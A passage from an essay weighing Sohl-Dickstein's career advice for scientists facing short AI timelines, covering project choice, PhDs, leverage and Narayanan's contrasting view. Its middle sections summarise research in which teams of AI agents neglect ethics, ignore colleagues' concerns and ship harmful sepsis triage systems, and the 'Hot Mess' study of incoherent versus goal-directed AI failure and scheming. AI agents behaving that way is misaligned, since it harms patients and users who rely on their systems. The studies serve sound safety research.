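The reef project is clearly the better choice. AI can't speed up the fieldwork, and a biologist who waited for a better model would have no healthy reefs left to record. Real choices are usually less clear, and Sohl-Dickstein doesn't explain how to weigh the questions against each other, apart from putting impact first. For example, the advice doesn't settle whether to choose a project with a large impact and 20 competitors.

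### Choosing something weirder

Sohl-Dickstein adds that people "never go weird enough", and that whatever project you have, you should do a weirder one. He reasons that people will judge a scientist by the best few projects of a career, so failures do little harm and a rare big success matters a lot. Ideally, he says, you can explain clearly why the project matters, but people look at you a little oddly at first and need a few minutes to understand it.

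Choosing weird projects works best for someone who can try many. If each project takes about six months and has a 10% chance of a major success, a researcher with five years can try ten and has a 65% chance of at least one major success. A researcher with two years can try only four and has a 34% chance. A short window therefore makes the strategy riskier for the individual, though shorter projects allow more attempts. A student who needs one solid result to graduate also has less reason to gamble than a tenured professor.

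### The areas he favours

Sohl-Dickstein lists six areas he likes, and says he has probably left out the most important ones.

- AI for science, such as modelling fusion reactors, weather, new materials or large groups of neurons. He thinks better scientific understanding is almost always good in expectation.
- Science on AI models. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is in his view neuroscience on AI, and still very primitive. Physicists, psychologists and economists could study models with their own methods too.
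- Safety research, because the field is small for its importance and people are still working out its basic questions, including how to classify the risks.
- Predicting and describing what AI will be able to do. He singles out the behaviour of many interacting agents as under-researched.
- Fair access to AI and to the wealth it creates. He recommends this to people who can stay pragmatic in a "toxic" political fight, and he counts better user interfaces as part of it.
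- Policy and government, where technical people are very scarce because the work is stressful, pays less and leaves no time for research.

Most people would call these good ideas, and Sohl-Dickstein treats that reaction as a warning sign. He can reply that an unusual project may sit inside a popular area, but his last example suggests a better reply. Even if everyone agrees that governments need technical experts, few experts will apply. Agreement is a bad sign only when it leads people to do the work, so the number of people working on an idea is a more reliable guide than how people react to it.

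A listener at MIT asked what would happen to research on the brain's efficiency if all neuroscientists studied AI models instead. Sohl-Dickstein mostly discussed energy, saying that a leading model uses more energy per word than a brain in a vat would, but less than a whole person does. He called research on more efficient computing fascinating, but didn't say who would study brains. By his own rubric, some neuroscientists should keep studying them, because a lab with electrodes and animals is better equipped than an AI company to collect brain data.

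### Teams of AI agents

At MIT, Sohl-Dickstein mentioned an unfinished paper on organisations made of AI agents, which appeared in April 2026 as *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues). The researchers gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. In ten tasks, the team was a consultancy whose agents had jobs such as research director or web-search intern and emailed each other while writing a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies, for example over discriminatory lending. In the other two, a team of coders built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

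With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters scored 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams, and they also rated the single agents' work higher, at 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

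Judging from the transcripts, one reason seems to be that agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't think about ethics. Another seems to be that when other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. The organisation's structure mattered little across 90 variants the researchers tried.

The gap depended heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even on its own, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly.

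*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, casts doubt on whether better models will solve the problem. It compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. In the sepsis task, the agents had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so they had to choose which to sacrifice. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, than for the same model working alone. The gap was 35 points for Opus 4.6 and only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

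Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help.

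Both papers tested mainly or only Anthropic's models. They fit the rubric rather well. The figures for Opus 4.1 went out of date within months, but the follow-up used the first paper's question and datasets to test newer models.

### Whether AI fails consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a safety paper with Sohl-Dickstein as a senior author, asked how very capable AI will go wrong. It might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" and do things that serve no goal at all. The researchers split a model's error into two parts:

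error = bias² + variance

If a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times and picks the same wrong answer every time, the error is all bias. If it switches between wrong answers, much of the error is variance. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared the longer half of the attempts at a question with the shorter half. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance,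 as theory predicts, but an agent can't average over actions it has already taken and can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected strongly. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, called the technical definition of incoherence uninteresting and argued that the paper switches between that definition and the word's ordinary meaning. The paper measures incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it can rise even when both fall. If total error falls from 40 to 10 and variance from 20 to 8, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

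*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the main result. For many questions, a short argument may be able to make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument can do so for more. The questions themselves would then cause longer reasoning to coincide with more scattered answers, regardless of the model.

In the comments under RobertM's post, the researchers accepted some of the criticism. One conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another apologised for a sloppy blog post about the paper but defended the paper's results, arguing that measured trends predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

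That is a fair general principle, but it matters what one measures. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question probably lacks some knowledge and needn't have a hidden goal. The experiments are good evidence that long chains of reasoning produce erratic mistakes, but much weaker evidence about whether a future AI would scheme, because most of the tasks gave the models no reason to scheme.

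Neither of the first two papers would pass the strictest version of the timescale rule. Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025 and published in January 2026, and the paper on AI organisations took at least eight months from the MIT talk to publication. Both fall within the ten-month threshold for a seven-month doubling time but exceed the four months that Sohl-Dickstein's example implies.

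## How to make career decisions

A PhD takes longer than almost any project that passes the timescale rule, so the rule applies to careers too. Sohl-Dickstein first asks people to plan their lives around the AI timeline they say they believe in. If half your brain believes that AI will utterly transform the world, he says, "you need to have your whole brain believe it". He is thinking of people who discuss AGI over beers and then plan their careers as though it weren't coming, like the student who prompted the talk.

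This demand for consistency is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to determine which plan to choose. It is sensible to assign some probability to many possible dates for AGI, so a good plan has to work tolerably well for most of them.

### Whether to do a PhD

Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, argued that your fit for a particular PhD matters much more than when AGI arrives. Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, illustrated this with forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus. The median date for AGI was July 2027, but forecasters gave that year only a 7% chance. They put 41% on a date after January 2029, six years away, and 9% on the question having already resolved. If work becomes worthless once AGI arrives, someone who delays a career by six years keeps 41/91 of its value, or 45%, after excluding the 9%. The delay is worth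 it if it makes the later work a bit more than twice as valuable.

Lawsen added that a PhD is more like a junior research job than more years of school, and cited a paper that Collin Burns had written by the second year of his PhD. Some careers also require a PhD.

The 45% figure overstates the case for the PhD because it counts a career that begins a month before AGI as a full career. Comparing years of work before AGI is fairer. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between two and five years from now, as in the talk's forecast. Someone who starts work today has 3.5 years of work before AGI on average. A student who first spends two years finishing a PhD has 1.5, so each of those years must be worth 2.3 times as much to compensate, or 1.7 times if research during the PhD counts for half. A new three-year PhD leaves eight months of work on average, and a five-year one leaves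 none.

That assumes the forecast is certain. If it instead has a 90% chance of being right, and people otherwise have 40-year careers, starting work today gives an average of 7.15 working years, and starting after a five-year PhD gives 3.5. The PhD is then worth doing if it doubles the value of each later year, even for someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive before they graduate. At 50% confidence, an improvement of about a quarter is enough. Lawsen's conclusion still holds for people who think short timelines are quite likely, because even a small chance of a long career adds so much to the average.

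Sohl-Dickstein's case against long training depends both on his AGI forecast and on his argument about leverage, that the years before AGI matter far more than ordinary years.

A commenter on Lawsen's post agreed that personal fit matters but thought Lawsen hadn't shown that timelines don't. The commenter argued that as people's timelines get shorter, the bar for doing a PhD should rise and fewer people should do one. Lawsen replied that fit can change the value of a PhD far more than timelines do, and doubted that a community should decide how many people ought to do what. These positions are compatible, since a small effect won't change most people's decisions but will change some of those that were close calls.

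*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a post on the same forum, argues that a PhD locks people in for three to seven years and makes them wait months or years to learn whether a project worked. But students can leave if AI progress speeds up, so they are less locked in than the post suggests.

A student near the end of a PhD has an easier decision. In *Letter to a PhD student*, the mathematician Bessis replied to a student who had heard that AGI was one to three years away. Bessis thought this unlikely, and advised the student to finish the PhD but not to assume that a postdoc should follow. He also recommended asking every year or so what the technology can now do and whether your work matters to anyone outside your own circle. Someone unsure about AGI probably gains more from this habit than from a fixed plan, because they can act on new evidence.

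### Choosing the biggest upside

People often give up some of what they want for a steadier career. Sohl-Dickstein thinks they should stop, because "There is no safe option." AGI puts every career at risk, and no choice can reduce that risk below a certain baseline, so playing it safe mostly means giving up reward.

An example with invented numbers shows what is missing. If they work out, a safe path is worth 10 and a bold path is worth 25, but the safe path works out 90% of the time and the bold one 30%. The table gives the average value of each path without AGI and with a 50% chance that AGI disrupts careers.

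| Effect of AGI | Safe path | Bold path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 7.5 |
| Disruption wipes out both paths | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| Disruption wipes out only the safe path | 4.5 | 7.5 |

A risk that halves the value of both paths leaves the safe one ahead. With these numbers, the bold path has the higher value only if the safe path's chance of surviving AGI is less than 83% of the bold path's.

Sohl-Dickstein may be using "baseline" in a slightly different sense, to mean that AGI sets a minimum chance of failure. If that minimum is 50%, the safe path's chance of success drops from 90% to 50%, while the bold path's stays the same because it already fails more than half the time. The bold path then has the higher expected payoff, 7.5 compared with 5. But this assumes that AGI ruins only bold attempts that would have failed anyway, and AI could also take the market from a startup that would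 otherwise have succeeded.

The argument for bold career choices assumes that AGI will disrupt safe paths more than bold ones. This is plausible for an academic career, because the main reward, tenure, may come a decade after the PhD. But many bold plans also have late rewards. A mathematician who spends 15 years on one theory is more exposed to disruption from AGI than an engineer who already earns a good salary. This risk favors rewards that arrive soon, whether the path is safe or bold.

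Averages also don't account for how much a person can afford to lose. Someone with children and no savings may reasonably prefer a steady income, especially if AI is about to make the next job harder to find. Sohl-Dickstein said that going for the biggest upside is probably good advice regardless of AGI. That may be right for a scientist whose reputation will rest on a few successes, but AGI strengthens the case less than he suggests.

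### Academia or industry

Sohl-Dickstein asks people what they are optimising for, such as love of science, fame, money or good colleagues. He also asks what their best alternative is, including startups, industry research and family, and whether they are in a "holding pattern" for a future career. He doesn't tell people to leave academia, but he says anyone who stays should do something that is possible only there.

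Sohl-Dickstein himself chose industry, and his slides list four reasons many academics have done the same: more leverage over the future, better access to cutting-edge problems, more resources and, in brackets, more money. The slides don't list the advantages of universities, which would surely include the freedom to publish. Anthropic could redact evidence from METR's assessment of its research, whereas a university group that tests AI models can usually publish whatever it finds.

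Anthropic and its staff benefit when talented people believe that AGI is close and that they can influence it most from inside a company. According to a Fortune headline from November 2026, the company's IPO was set to make the average employee worth over $40 million. This doesn't make Sohl-Dickstein's advice wrong, and he also recommends government jobs, which benefit Anthropic much less directly. But a student choosing between an AI lab and a university should also ask someone who stayed at a university.

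Some reasons to doubt the academic path have little to do with AI. According to Bessis, universities hired so many researchers in the late twentieth century largely to teach a growing number of undergraduates, and that growth has stalled. Leaving isn't always final, at least for someone who has already had a successful career. Bessis left a permanent research post at 35 and returned to full-time intellectual work 15 years later as an independent author.

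### Leverage

Sohl-Dickstein argues that small choices early in exponential growth have "absolutely huge consequences". He says two scientists proposed a standard protocol for email around 1980, and today anyone can email anyone. Nobody did the same for chat until a decade later, and people on different chat apps still can't message each other. George Gey transformed biology by freely sharing HeLa cells, the first human cell line that could divide indefinitely. But doctors had taken the cells from a cancer patient without her permission, which Sohl-Dickstein thinks left the field on a shaky foundation. In his slides, he also lists the choice of lead as a petrol additive.

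To show that AI is still at an early stage, he said there were clear paths to 10,000 times the computing power "currently" used for AI. The figure matches Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. But that is 10,000 times the computation for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The largest known run by the time of the talk, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. The remaining increase was therefore about 400-fold:

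(2 × 10²⁹) / (5 × 10²⁶) = 400

Sohl-Dickstein overstated the growth still to come by a factor of 25, measured from the largest model. Measured from Claude Opus 4, the growth still to come was about 1,300-fold, though Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* calls its estimate for that model speculative. A run 10,000 times the size of Grok 4's would need 2.5 times the computation at the top of Epoch AI's range for a network of US data centres in 2030.

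A 400-fold increase is still enormous, and his picture of people standing on the flat part of the curve still holds after the correction. Growth has continued at five times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which would produce a 400-fold increase in 3.7 years. Longer construction times may slow the growth of a lab's total computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, but not necessarily the growth of its training runs.

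Exponential growth alone doesn't give anyone leverage, though. If a quantity *x* doubles every *d* months and you add a small amount *a* today, then after *t* months:

total = (*x* + *a*) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Your addition, *a*, grows at the same rate as the existing work, *x*, so its share of the total stays at *a*/(*x* + *a*). Being early helps because *x* is still small. One researcher is 1% of a field of 100 people and 0.01% of a field of 10,000. This favours safety research and other small fields over AI as a whole, which is already very large.

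In the email example, by contrast, people use the standard because everyone else does, so it becomes harder to replace as more people join. Someone who wants this kind of influence should look for choices that others will copy and then find hard to reverse, such as a data format or a rule about what companies must disclose.

Sohl-Dickstein also picked his examples because they turned out to matter. Other engineers in 1980 made proposals that are now forgotten, and a fair estimate of a typical person's leverage would have to include them. It would also have to account for whether someone else would soon have done the same thing, which is the redundancy question in his own rubric. For example, a second team might well have standardised email within a few years.

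Most of the people in Sohl-Dickstein's examples couldn't have foreseen how far the effects of their actions would spread, and they couldn't always tell whether those effects would be good. Lead is a partial exception, since doctors already knew it was poisonous. Influence is only useful to someone who can tell whether its effects will be good. For some of the choices Sohl-Dickstein lists, this is fairly easy to predict. A researcher who picks a model design that people can inspect, rather than an equally good one that they can't, will probably make AI a little safer. The effect of joining one lab instead of another is much harder to predict.

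### Narayanan's answer

Arvind Narayanan's talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) gives a very different answer to young researchers' fears about AI. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was speaking at ICML, another of the main machine-learning conferences. He expects AI to amplify people's abilities and thinks now is the best time to build skills that complement it.

He separates what AI can do from what happens as a result. Developers improve models, companies turn them into products, some people adopt those early, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun. When factory owners first got electricity, they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. They took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever they needed it, and to rearrange the factory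 around the assembly line.

According to Narayanan, software engineers spend perhaps a third of their effort on coding and debugging, and the rest on deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what they deliver. If AI eliminated the coding and debugging but didn't change the rest, an engineer would work only 1.5 times as fast. His team also measured the reliability of AI agents, including whether an agent that succeeds at a task once will succeed again. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

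Narayanan expects people to do less building and more evaluation, which means judging whether AI's output is any good and what it should aim for. He suggested that evaluation papers might fill half of a conference like ICML, though he admitted he was making up the number. He also has a stake in this, since he leads a team that evaluates AI agents and used the keynote to advertise a job on it.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports some direct evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers. Their team gave agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people had solved but not yet published. This meant the agents couldn't look up the answer, and the people who knew the problem best could judge the result. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The team plans to repeat the test with better models, and expects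 AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

Other parts of the case are weaker. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown and that translators have kept their jobs, although AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. But Sohl-Dickstein expects demand for the best people to rise before it collapses, so a healthy job market today fits both views. Slow institutions also protect some jobs more than others. New drugs need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years, while theoretical work faces few such delays. Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science, with a few possible exceptions such as Erdős problems. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematics manuscripts a few months later make that much harder to believe, at least for mathematics.

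### Using AI tools

Sohl-Dickstein advises researchers to force themselves to use AI tools, even though the tools are awkward and hard to learn. He compares them to horseless carriages, which were also awkward but still beat horse-drawn ones. He thinks getting good work out of a language model takes much the same skill as supervising a graduate student, because both require setting a clear task at the right level of detail.

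Narayanan uses AI tools heavily and spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working. He worries that people will be tempted to give AI the tasks they are worst at, lose what little skill they had, and depend on it more next time. He calls this the "dependence spiral" and recommends mastering a task before using AI for it. If he isn't exhausted at the end of the day, he thinks he has left too much to AI.

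The comparison with graduate students partly supports Narayanan. A good supervisor can spot a bad analysis because they have done many themselves, and a first-year student who has always left the analysis to Claude can't. But if AI will soon do and check analyses better than any person, the months a student spends mastering analysis are wasted. Sohl-Dickstein warns against AI first drafts, so he sees some of the danger, at least in writing.

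Students may not get to choose whether they use AI, because labs differ on whether they allow it. In *Universities are failing this AI moment*, Blekhman (2026) describes a panel for new biology faculty at the University of Chicago, where some labs used AI for essentially everything and others banned it. A student who wants to follow Sohl-Dickstein's or Blekhman's advice should ask about a lab's AI policy before joining.

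### If the other one is right

If adaptation to AI takes decades, a young scientist who followed Sohl-Dickstein's advice would still have several finished projects and plenty of practice with AI. Narayanan warns that people who bet on AI replacing them will have lost perhaps the best time in history to build skills. He mainly means people who rush to make money before their skills become worthless, which Sohl-Dickstein doesn't recommend. The serious mistake would be to skip slow training, such as a PhD, that is hard to go back to at 35.

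Suppose someone follows Narayanan's advice and AGI arrives in 2028. Ten hours a week until then is at least 500 hours, much of it spent learning skills that machines would soon perform better. That is a modest loss, especially if the person enjoyed the learning. It would be worse to treat the next two years as the start of a long career if they were the last chance to influence how AI turns out.

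Evaluation is useful whether AI timelines are short or long. Narayanan expects it to occupy more and more people for decades, and Sohl-Dickstein's favoured areas include measuring what AI can do and how groups of agents behave. A student can also start with a small project and learn within months whether it works, which suits a short timeline.
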